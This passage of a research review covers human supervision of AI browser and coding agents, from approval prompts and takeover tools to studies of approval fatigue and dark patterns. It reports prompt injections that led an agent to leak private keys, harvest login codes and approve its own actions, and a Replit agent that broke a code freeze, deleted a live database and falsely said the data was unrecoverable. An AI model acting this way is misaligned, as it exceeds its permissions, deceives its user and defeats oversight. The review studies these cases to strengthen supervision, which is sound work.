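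The 12 participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in a group that size. When they spotted an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6. The marks may partly explain this. The researchers added them by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met got a green tick.

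### Attacks on the agent

Mozannar and colleagues also tested the agent in 24 attack scenarios. Some were direct requests to read private files, and others were tricks such as a fake browser update. Twelve used prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains text that a model may mistake for its user's instructions. None of the attacks worked on the default version. In most cases the agent asked for approval or proposed a new plan and waited. Even with approval, it couldn't have read the private files because it ran in an isolated environment that didn't contain them.

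With the protections switched off, GPT-4o resisted the fake updates and similar tricks, but prompt injections succeeded. They made the agent send out private keys, search email for one-time login codes and create a new access key for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. In one case the agent logged in to Magentic-UI's own interface and approved its own actions. The default version blocks the address of that interface so that the agent can't do this.

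The default version also starts with a fresh browser that isn't signed in to anything. A user who takes over to log in gives up part of that protection. Mozannar and colleagues describe a scenario in which a news article page requests excessive access to the reader's Google account. They note that the agent might grant it on its own if the user had signed in to Google during an earlier task.

### What Microsoft changed afterwards

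The models in the 2025 tests are now old, and Microsoft has since rebuilt the system around its own small models. In *Fara-7B*, Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) used an extended version of the Magentic team of agents to produce examples of completed web tasks, then trained a small browser model on them. They trained it to stop at "critical points", where the next action would use personal information in a transaction, contact someone on the user's behalf or be hard to reverse. The training examples didn't cover what to do after such a point, so the model could find a flight but had not learned to book it.

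Its successor, described in *Fara-1.5* by Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), is trained to take irreversible actions once it has the user's permission. The team built working copies of six kinds of site, including email and a calendar, where the model could practise these actions safely. If someone asks it to register them for a workshop and supplies all the details, it fills in the form and asks before submitting it. If the request also includes the words "Submit when complete", it submits the form without asking. This saves an interruption, but the user approves the form before seeing what the agent put in it.

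To produce the new training examples, Awadallah and colleagues replaced the team of agents with a single agent running on GPT-5.4. Success on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on popular websites, rose from 67% to 83%. A strong agent evidently no longer needs a team for browsing, though the result doesn't show that teams work worse, because the model and the design changed together. The nine-billion-parameter version of Fara1.5 scored 86.6% on WebVoyager, above Magentic-UI's 82.2%, although testing methods for that benchmark vary. These scores don't measure how much a person's help would add to the newer models.

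MagenticLite, which replaced Magentic-UI in May 2026, kept both user takeover and approval requests. In a demonstration in *MagenticLite* by Behl, Shi and Mozannar, the agent has to email a document and asks for help with the login. The user takes control of the browser and signs in, and the agent then writes the email. The new system plans one step at a time, which makes it easier to change course. In *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, Microsoft Research lists the features it kept from Magentic-UI, which don't include the editable plan that participants liked.

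MagenticLite also checks for risky actions differently from Magentic-UI. According to a diagram of MagenticLite, the software around the models detects risky code, while Fara1.5 itself detects forms, payments and logins. The model that clicks in the browser therefore also decides whether to ask the user first. In Magentic-UI, a separate judge made that decision and had a chance to catch a click that the browsing agent had misunderstood.

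## CowCorpus: when people step in, and whether a model can predict it

Magentic-UI's developers wrote by hand its rule for when to interrupt the user, because they had no record of when an interruption would have helped. CowCorpus, a 2026 dataset, is a partial substitute for such a record. It contains 400 browsing sessions in which a person could take over from an agent at any moment. Its creators also trained models to predict when people would step in.

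### CowPilot and its five-second window

The participants used CowPilot, a Chrome extension whose agent works in the user's own browser, so a takeover doesn't involve a remote computer. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2025) call its routine "suggest-then-execute" in *CowPilot*. Before each action, the extension highlights the button or field the agent is about to use and displays the agent's reasoning. The agent goes ahead unless the user objects within five seconds.

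CowPilot carries out its next action unless the user stops it, whereas an agent that requests approval waits for an answer. CowPilot's approach saves the user dozens of clicks but requires them to keep watching. If the next action is "Place order" and the user looks away for five seconds, the order goes through.

A user who objects can work on the page directly while the extension records their clicks, typing and scrolling, then press "resume" when they have finished. Much of the recording is irrelevant, such as the mouse passing over a menu, so a language model removes those events and translates the rest into the commands the agent uses. When the agent resumes, it has a single history of its own actions and the user's.

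Operator and Magentic-UI relied on users to describe their changes. With CowPilot, if a user deletes the coffee from a grocery basket, the agent can tell from the history that a person removed it, but not why. This creates a privacy risk, because a password typed during a takeover could also end up in the history. OpenAI avoided this by not recording takeovers.

In one example, the agent had to find a post in a forum about space and open its comments. It reached the list of forums but couldn't find the right one. The user opened the forum and pressed "resume", and the agent finished the task.

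Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites. They ran the agent on GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

| Who did the tasks | Tasks completed | Agent steps per task | Human steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama with a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
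| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

The participants were three of the researchers, so these results are probably close to the best case. The gap between 95% and 89% is less than two tasks. The reduction in effort is more convincing, since working with GPT-4o cut the person's steps from about ten to one. With Llama, people completed fewer tasks than they did alone.

### Who stepped in, and why

For CowCorpus, 20 people each used CowPilot, running on GPT-4o, for ten tasks set by the researchers and ten of their own choosing. Each run produced a trajectory, an ordered record of the actions taken and the pages seen. The 400 trajectories contain more than 4,200 actions.

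The researchers report a total of 1,476 human actions, but this doesn't match their own averages per task, so the times in their appendix are a safer guide to how much people did. On the set tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93 seconds and the person for 24. On the self-chosen tasks, the agent averaged 72 seconds and the person 14. People therefore did roughly a sixth to a fifth of the work by time, not counting time spent watching.

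Participants often stepped in because the agent had made a mistake or was stuck in a loop. Huq and colleagues had seen the same in their own test, for example when the agent clicked "Customers" while looking for an order. Participants also took over when they didn't like the agent's choice, sometimes because of a preference they had never stated, and when the agent couldn't operate an element of the page.

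These cases fit two of the three reasons an agent may need a person: it can't do a step or doesn't know what the person wants. The third, lack of permission, rarely comes up, perhaps because nearly all the participants chose to look up information and only about six chose shopping or booking tasks, which are more likely to require a login or a payment.

The sample is also narrow, since the participants were all between 20 and 30 and most used AI several times a day. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and pick which attempt to submit, so some of the worst runs may be missing.

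#### Four measures and four groups

The researchers compared participants by how often they stepped in, how far into the task they did so, how much they did each time, and whether they gave control back. To apply these measures to a single run, suppose a restaurant booking takes ten steps. The agent does steps 1 to 3, and the user corrects the date in steps 4 and 5. The agent continues from step 6 to step 8, and the user finishes the booking in steps 9 and 10.

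| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Interventions ÷ all steps | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 |
| Intensity | Human steps ÷ interventions | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 |
| Position | Average of (first step of the intervention ÷ all steps) | (0.4 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.65 |
| Handback rate | Interventions after which the agent resumed ÷ all interventions | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |

The researchers sorted the participants into four groups. "Hands-off" users never stepped in, "hands-on" users stepped in often, and "collaborative" users took turns with the agent. "Takeover" users rarely stepped in, but when they did, they tended to finish the task themselves.

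Hands-on users expect the agent to resume after they correct it, so it needs information about what they changed. The handoff matters more for takeover users, because they have to finish the task from wherever the agent left it. CowCorpus covers only 20 people in four groups, or five per group on average, which is too few to show how common each style is.

### Predicting the next intervention

The researchers then tested whether a model could predict at each step if the user would intervene, given a screenshot, a text outline of the page and the actions so far. They tuned two open models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, on CowCorpus and compared them with untuned versions and three commercial models on 251 steps.

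People stepped in at only 37 of the 251 steps. A program that always predicts "no intervention" is right 85.3% of the time but useless for deciding when to ask for help, so the researchers also used a Perfect Timing Score, which measures how close a prediction comes to the actual intervention. If the user steps in at step 6, a prediction at step 6 scores higher than one at step 4, and a model that never predicts an intervention scores zero. A setting called alpha determines how much a mistimed prediction lowers the score.

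In the table, an alarm is a step at which the model predicted an intervention. The alarm counts are calculated from the published precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of interventions that the model predicted).

| Predictor | Alarms | Correct alarms (of 37 possible) | Step accuracy | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0 |
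| Always predicts one | 251 | 37 | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| Gemma 27B, untuned | about 221 | 34 | 0.239 | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B, tuned | 16 | 8 | 0.853 | 0.303 |
| LLaVA 8B, tuned | 17 | 8 | 0.817 | 0.201 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 67 | 12 | 0.681 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 16 | 0.681 | 0.262 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 8 | 0.741 | 0.147 |

The reported 61.4–63.4% improvement from tuning is a gain in percentage points of step accuracy over the untuned versions of the same two models. Gemma rose from 23.9% to 85.3% and LLaVA from 18.3% to 81.7%. But untuned Gemma predicted an intervention at nearly every step, so most of its gain came from learning that people seldom step in. Tuned Gemma was exactly as accurate as the program that never predicts an intervention, because its eight false alarms offset its eight correct ones.

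Tuned Gemma is still more useful than that program. Half of its alarms were right, compared with about a fifth for the commercial models, so an agent that used it would rarely bother the user for nothing. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

Its lead over Claude 4 Sonnet in timing, 0.303 to 0.293, is too small to mean much. Adding two examples to Claude's prompt lowered its score to 0.149, and letting it reason before answering lowered the score to 0.164. Gemini's score rose to 0.287 with two examples. The commercial models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better without any tuning.

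The researchers also tested whether knowing what the person did earlier in the task helps a model predict interventions. With that history, Claude's step accuracy rose from 76.3% to 81.4%. But the other score they report for this test is only possible if Claude caught no interventions, with or without the history, so the improvement came from raising fewer false alarms.

There may be a limit to how well any model can predict when someone will step in. That depends on the person's patience, their tastes and whether they are looking at the screen, and little of this can be seen from the page. The researchers tried to account for some of these differences by tuning a separate version of LLaVA for each group that intervened. Each version usually did best on its own group, but the hands-on version did better than the takeover version on the takeover group. The takeover data contained only 11 interventions,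 compared with 37 for the hands-on group.

### PlowPilot: asking only when the model expects an intervention

The researchers used the tuned models in PlowPilot, a version of CowPilot with the same underlying agent. PlowPilot asks the user to step in only when the model predicts that they are likely to intervene, so users no longer have to check every suggestion within five seconds.

Ratings rose 26.5% among four of the original 20 participants in the first reported results, and 36.8% in a 16-person study reported later. The four returning participants each did another 20 tasks with the model tuned for their group, and rated the system on six points, including how much control they felt they had and whether stepping in was worth the effort. Agreement that the agent had saved them time averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.05 for CowPilot in the original study.

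Both results compare new ratings with earlier ratings of CowPilot. No group used the old version again at the same time, so part of the rise in ratings may come from practice or from knowing that the system was supposed to be better. The four participants who returned may also have liked the agent more than the 16 who didn't. A fair test would give each person both versions in random order.

The satisfaction ratings also don't show that PlowPilot asked at the right moments. LLaVA caught only 8 of the 37 interventions in the test, so PlowPilot probably stayed silent at most of the points where users would once have stepped in. Users may have been happier simply because it interrupted them less. The ratings don't measure whether users got the right flight or the right answer.

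### Morae: pausing when there is a choice to make

An agent can also decide when to stop by looking for choices the user should make. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built an agent that does this for blind and low-vision people. Many of them browse with a screen reader, which reads a page aloud piece by piece, so they can't check what an agent is doing at a glance.

Peng and colleagues began by giving four blind or low-vision people an ordinary browser agent for a week. The participants made 576 requests that the agent could in principle carry out. The agent reported completing 484 but had done only 189 of those correctly. In 113 of the others it had plainly failed, for example by adding the "cheapest" item to the basket without sorting by price. In the remaining 182 it had made a choice the user should have made. In 107 of these, the request left out something important, such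 as a travel date, and in the other 75, several options fitted equally well.

One participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several flavours had the same lowest price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the rest. The researchers later reviewed cases like this with the participants and found that in 95% of the cases, the participant hadn't known there was a choice. One said that without the interview, "I wouldn't know there were several choices at the same price."

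#### How Morae decides to pause

Morae runs on GPT-4o. Before each action, the model writes questions about what might be unclear and answers them itself, using the request, the current page and its earlier actions. It might ask whether several products fit the request, or whether a required date is missing. In simplified form, the procedure is:

```
at each step:
    if an action is still needed to reveal the options:
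        do it
    otherwise, check whether the user has a choice to make:
        no: continue with the task
        yes, and the user would have enough details to decide: pause and ask
        yes, but details are missing: collect them first
```

For the sparkling water, the agent has to search and sort by price before it can ask a useful question, because it can't see the tie until then. Once it also has the flavours and ratings, Morae plays a tone and displays a short form listing the options, which a screen reader can navigate. The user selects a flavour and the agent adds it to the basket. If a flight request has no date or ticket type, the form lists the missing details and any default values.

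#### What the tests found

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which required a pause. An agent passed those only if it paused at exactly the step the researchers had marked, and passed the rest only if it finished without pausing. The table also includes a version of the same agent that was simply told to pause whenever the user's preference was unclear.

| Agent | Passed, pause needed | Passed, no pause needed | Passed overall |
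|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to pause | 18.0% | 33.1% | 25.5% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 55.2% |

Simply telling GPT-4o to ask when in doubt worked badly. Morae did better than Operator on tasks where the user had a choice to make, but worse on the others, so its small overall lead depends on the even split between the two kinds of task. On these figures, Operator would pass more tasks overall if fewer than about 42% required a pause. In the field study, at least 32% of the feasible requests required one.

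That calculation gives all failures equal weight. An unnecessary question takes the user a few seconds to answer, but a wrong choice may go unnoticed until the delivery arrives. For someone who can't easily inspect the basket, Morae's extra pauses may be worthwhile.

Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and the ordinary agent from the field study. They worked on nine tasks in a shop, a calendar and a document editor.

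| Average | Ordinary agent | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preference | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time per task, in seconds | 56 | 87 | 129 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, although it took 50% longer than Operator. The pauses only partly explain this preference, because Morae also played a sound for each action and ran in the participant's own browser, where their screen reader worked. Operator displayed its remote browser as a stream of images, which screen readers can't read. Testing a version of Morae with the same sounds but no pauses would have shown how much the pauses mattered.

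### Predicting an intervention or detecting a choice

The field study shows a problem with training a model on interventions alone. A person who doesn't know that three flavours cost the same won't stop the agent, so a dataset like CowCorpus would count that step as one where the agent didn't need to ask. A model trained on the data would then learn not to ask at the point where Morae would pause. Sighted users miss things too, as the Magentic-UI participants did when the agent estimated the youth price for the aquarium.

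A choice is also easier to identify than an intention. Two of Peng and colleagues' annotators separately judged whether requests were ambiguous and agreed closely, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Morae made about 70% of the needed pauses, and about 60% of its pauses were correct. Tuned Gemma predicted 22% of interventions, and half of the interventions it predicted happened. These results aren't directly comparable, because half of Morae's tasks required a pause, while people stepped in at only 15% of the CowCorpus steps.

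Looking for choices doesn't catch the agent's own mistakes, however. If Morae clicks the wrong tab, the user has no choice to make, so nothing prompts it to pause. Users can ask a second model to check the finished task, but by then the agent may already have sent an email. CowCorpus includes interventions that correct such mistakes, so a model trained on them could in principle learn to recognise when an agent is going wrong.

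Morae also applies the same test for pausing to every user. One participant was comfortable letting the agent continue alone but thought others would want more frequent pauses, and suggested a setting to control this. Peng and colleagues propose scoring how necessary each pause is and learning a different threshold for each user. Records of past interventions could help set that threshold, but whether there was a choice to make would still depend on the page.

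Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, built a cinema-booking assistant for cases where the available options don't satisfy a preference the user has already stated. It keeps a list of what the user has asked for and marks each item as essential or preferred. If the user insists on IMAX and the chosen cinema has no IMAX screening that day, the assistant suggests going back to a particular earlier step, such as the choice of cinema. It also records the failed combination so that the user doesn't try it again.

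In an experiment with 33 people, bookings made with MAESTRO left fewer essential requirements unmet than those made with a version that only gave advice in the chat. The two versions didn't differ significantly in completion time or success rate. Users had to state their preferences for MAESTRO to work, and the sparkling-water buyer hadn't mentioned a flavour.

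## How well people supervise an agent at work

A person who can take over at any moment still has to notice when something needs correcting, and CowCorpus can't show how often people miss it. To measure that, researchers have to know in advance what will go wrong, so in several recent experiments they planted the problem themselves.

### Manipulative web pages

A dark pattern is a web design, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share data, that steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used dark patterns to compare agents, people, and people supervising an agent. They built 16 websites modelled on well-known shopping, social media and video sites. Each had one dark pattern and one ordinary task, such as buying a pack of paper towels.

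They first ran six agents without human supervision. Four used general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with added software to control a browser. The other two were Operator and Claude's computer-use agent. All six resisted false deadlines and wording meant to shame them, but apparently by accident, because they tended to pick the first or cheapest product. No agent recognised the manipulation in more than six of the 16 tasks. Recognising it didn't always help, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed an extra item in the basket and checked out anyway.

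Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the designs and stopping to ask the user about the other five. Tang and colleagues then recruited 22 people, who each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it continue if they approved of the agent's actions, or skip the task if they disagreed. Nobody told them that the study was about dark patterns.

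The table shows how often people avoided each design.

| Design | How it works | Operator alone | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad defaults | A box agreeing to share data is already ticked | Asked | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | Confusing wording hides what a tick means | Asked | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure | The site presses for unnecessary personal information | Asked | 25.0% | 50.0% |
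| Forced registration | An optional account looks compulsory | Asked | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Hidden information | Important terms look irrelevant | Asked | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Bait and switch | A choice leads somewhere unexpected, such as an advert styled as a search result | Avoided | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Hiding information | The site conceals something until late, here an extra item in the basket | Avoided | 70.0% | 100% |
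| Visual manipulation | The layout makes one option stand out | Avoided | 90.9% | 100% |
| Emotional manipulation | Words or images play on feelings | Avoided | 83.3% | 100% |
| Nagging | Repeated interruptions push another action | Avoided | 83.3% | 100% |
| Scarcity claims | The site exaggerates low stock or popularity | Avoided | 90.9% | 100% |
| Social proof | The site misreports what other people do | Avoided | 100% | 90.9% |
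| Adding steps | Needless screens slow the user down | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Choice overload | Too many options make comparison hard | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Urgency | The site invents a deadline | Avoided | 100% | 100% |
| Shaming | The wording makes refusal embarrassing | Avoided | 100% | 100% |

Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their figures avoidance improved in ten, tied at 100% in four and declined in two. Only about 11 people saw each design in each condition, so one person's choice changes a rate by about nine percentage points.

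Much of the improvement probably came from Operator. On the 11 designs that it avoided by itself, the supervisor had little to correct, and the supervised rate averaged 98%. The five designs where it stopped to ask are a better test of the supervisor, and the rate there averaged 54%, compared with 33% for people working alone. The pause seems to have helped with the pre-ticked box and the trick question, but two-thirds of supervisors still missed the hidden terms, and three-quarters let the agent create an account that the site didn't require.

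Participants could also avoid a manipulative design without noticing it. They often ended a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and this counted as avoidance. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, they said no in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did alone.

### What the split screen does to attention

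The participants saw Operator's plan as text on one side and its browser on the other, a layout several other agents also use. Eight of the 22 described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. The text described what the agent was doing but not why, so 13 had to guess its reasons. One assumed the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest.

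Supervisors also tended to look only at what the agent had selected. One said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then revisited the site and decided they might be too small. Someone who takes over after supervising this way knows the current page but may not know which alternatives the agent rejected.

Tang and colleagues recommend putting the explanation on the web page, next to the button or product it concerns, and marking which parts of the page the agent has read. This would save supervisors from looking back and forth, which is a reasonable guess because they didn't compare layouts. Moving the same text onto the page wouldn't supply the reasons it leaves out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that better explanations can create false confidence.

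### Sidekick: keeping track of an agent while doing other work

Most people won't watch an agent continuously, because they delegate tasks in order to do something else. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to keep these users informed. It translates the agent's messages and screenshots into different signals depending on where the user's attention is, but doesn't operate the computer itself.

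While the user works on something else, Sidekick shows a small window with a one-sentence summary, a thumbnail of the agent's screen and a colour. A second model compares screenshots from before and after each action to judge whether it worked. The colour starts as green and turns yellow after more than three failed actions in a row, orange after more than six and red after more than eight, when Sidekick pauses the agent. When the user returns, Sidekick plays a narrated replay of what the agent did, and the agent waits until it ends. If the user stays to watch, Sidekick reads the agent's reasoning aloud and marks each click on the screen, much as Tang and colleagues recommend.

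Chang and colleagues tested supervision with 30 people, who solved two-digit sums while an agent copied students' marks into a spreadsheet. The researchers had told the agent to introduce two errors into each column. Participants earned three points for each correct mark and lost twelve for each wrong one. In pilot sessions with a smaller penalty, participants had overlooked the errors, which suggests that supervision depends heavily on how much the supervisor loses from a mistake.

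Each session lasted eight minutes. One comparison version had an ordinary chat, and another added a small window with text summaries whose colour never changed.

| Arrangement | Total score | Spreadsheet errors | Seconds per check on the agent | Workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person without an agent | 115.2 | – | – | 63.8 |
| Agent with chat | 148.4 | 2.51 | 12.8 | 53.0 |
| Agent with chat and text window | 138.6 | 2.32 | 10.5 | 56.5 |
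| Agent with Sidekick | 162.4 | 1.31 | 8.6 | 54.1 |

Sidekick roughly halved the errors compared with chat, and people didn't spend more time checking. Total scores were also higher with Sidekick than with chat, but the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.079). The text window did no better than chat alone. One participant said the window's constant colour "made it seem everything was fine", so a status display that can't show problems may be worse than having no display.

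In interviews, 21 participants said the colours helped them step in on time. The colours probably helped most when the agent got stuck. The window turns yellow only after more than three failures in a row, so two wrong marks in a column wouldn't trigger it, and the replay may have done more to expose the planted errors. The experiment tested all the features together, so their separate effects are unknown.

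People need the most help with errors that show no obvious sign of failure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite a defect. Participants readily found the fault when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They either ran checks that couldn't reveal the defect or misread the evidence. Most of the web agents' failures that Yin and colleagues recorded were also silent.

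### What a 97% approval rate means

Users don't have to be watching at the right moment to respond to an approval request, but they can answer it without reading it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Earlier that year, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

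According to jc-aiwiki, an online summary of Anthropic's report on agent autonomy, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns. The two trends are consistent, because someone who approves every step can refuse one and has less need to interrupt. Anthropic cautions that some of the shift may come from users adjusting the settings to suit a preference they already had. The figures show that people supervise differently as they gain experience, but they don't measure whether people catch more mistakes.

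A 97% approval rate could mean that users click without looking, or that the agent is nearly always right. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user refuses 30. If exactly those 30 were bad, the user's supervision was perfect. If 200 were bad and the user caught 30 of them, 170 bad actions went ahead. The approval rate is the same in both cases:

refusal rate = (share of bad requests × share of those refused) + (share of good requests × share of those refused)

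The evidence for inattention comes mainly from a test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic published the test to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check. Even so, it is hard to explain so few refusals by the agent being right, because the command was wrong every time.

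Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some requests. But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. Their lower rejection rate for permission prompts therefore doesn't show that they should refuse more commands.

Both explanations are probably true. If users caught dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers and refused nothing else, more than a fifth of all requests would have to be dangerous to produce a 3% refusal rate, which is implausible for routine programming. More likely, nearly all requests are harmless, most refusals have other reasons, and users would miss many of the rare dangerous requests.

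### When the prompt leaves out what matters

People can also read a request carefully and still approve the wrong action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so the approval request gives the user no reason to refuse.

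Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
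| The same facts, with the action's overall effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, but the drop from 55% to 32.5% suggests that many bad approvals came from missing information. The better prompts took at least twice as long to answer as the short description, and people may not accept that delay dozens of times a day. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers also had more reason to stay alert than most users do.

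Uninformative prompts and automatic approval also appear in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

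Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't necessarily make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. When a model allowed eight harmless actions and asked about the other ten, people blocked 53.9% of the overreaching ones.

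A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 prompts each but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had mostly chosen "ask", and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison is less reliable. Also, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

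The people asked to approve every action were selective. They allowed 88% of calls to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% of public posts announcing that the user was travelling. Some of what Yan counts as overreach may have been help that people were happy to accept.

### Data that would separate the explanations

To find out why people approve so many requests, researchers would need to know which real requests should have been refused. Independent reviewers could judge a random sample, including approved requests, without seeing the users' answers. If they found almost nothing to refuse, the high approval rate would mostly reflect a reliable agent. It still wouldn't show that users were paying attention, because they would have had few bad requests to catch.

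To tell fatigue apart from missing information, researchers would have to plant requests to approve dangerous commands in people's own work, and remove each command before it could run. The planted requests would have to be rare, and researchers would have to choose at random how many ordinary prompts came first. If people caught a smaller share of the planted requests as prompts accumulated, that would point to fatigue. If they caught few from the first prompt but more when the prompt stated the consequences, that would point to missing information. Anthropic's test partly covers fatigue and Hossain and colleagues' experiment partly covers missing information, but neither took place in people's own work.

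Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may approve out of fatigue. An agent that learns from past approvals when to stop asking could therefore take a tired user's approvals as a sign of trust.

Anthropic has stopped relying on the user for most of these decisions. In August 2026 it began making "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, starting with new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode a separate model checks actions and blocks risky ones, whereas Magentic-UI's action guard passes them to the user. The model blocked 89% of the planted commands that the testers mostly approved. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped its instructions, the model missed 17%. Anthropic warned that auto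 mode couldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user, who may not have looked at a request for hours, then has to judge requests from an agent that has repeatedly tried things it shouldn't. This is the situation Bainbridge warned about.

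## When a person cannot stop the agent in time

A user can forbid an action, or see it happening, and still be unable to stop it. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. In February 2026, an email agent called OpenClaw deleted a researcher's messages while she was telling it to stop.

### The Replit database

Replit runs a website where people build software by describing it to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with the agent around a database of business contacts. He told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission.

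Lemkin said he had given one order eleven times in capital letters. *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, from his company SaaStr, identifies that order as the freeze. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), however, the remark follows a complaint that the agent had filled a database with fictional people, so Lemkin may have meant a different order.

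During the freeze, the agent ran commands that erased 1,206 executive records and about 1,200 company profiles. Lemkin had no chance to intervene, because he returned to the project to find the records already gone, according to a Fast Company report quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that developers seldom watch coding agents in real time and mostly check the work afterwards.

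Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin it had panicked when database queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote the explanation after the event and was wrong about other things. SaaStr's account gives a firmer cause, which is that the test and live versions of the app shared one database. Lemkin hadn't realised this, and it meant that anything the agent did to the data while developing the app also affected the live records.

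The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and on 19 July he wrote that it had worked. Replit had already documented that a rollback included database changes, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out. But according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

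On 20 July Lemkin tried to impose another code freeze, and the agent broke it almost immediately. He wrote, "There is no way to enforce a code freeze."

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode. By October, according to Sawers (2025), users could discuss a project in "plan mode" without the agent changing code or data. Replit's *Development and production* now states that the agent can't modify the live database, although for most apps it can read a copy. Protecting the live data therefore no longer depends on the agent obeying an instruction. The code has less protection, because plan mode prevents changes only while the user stays in it.

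### The OpenClaw inbox

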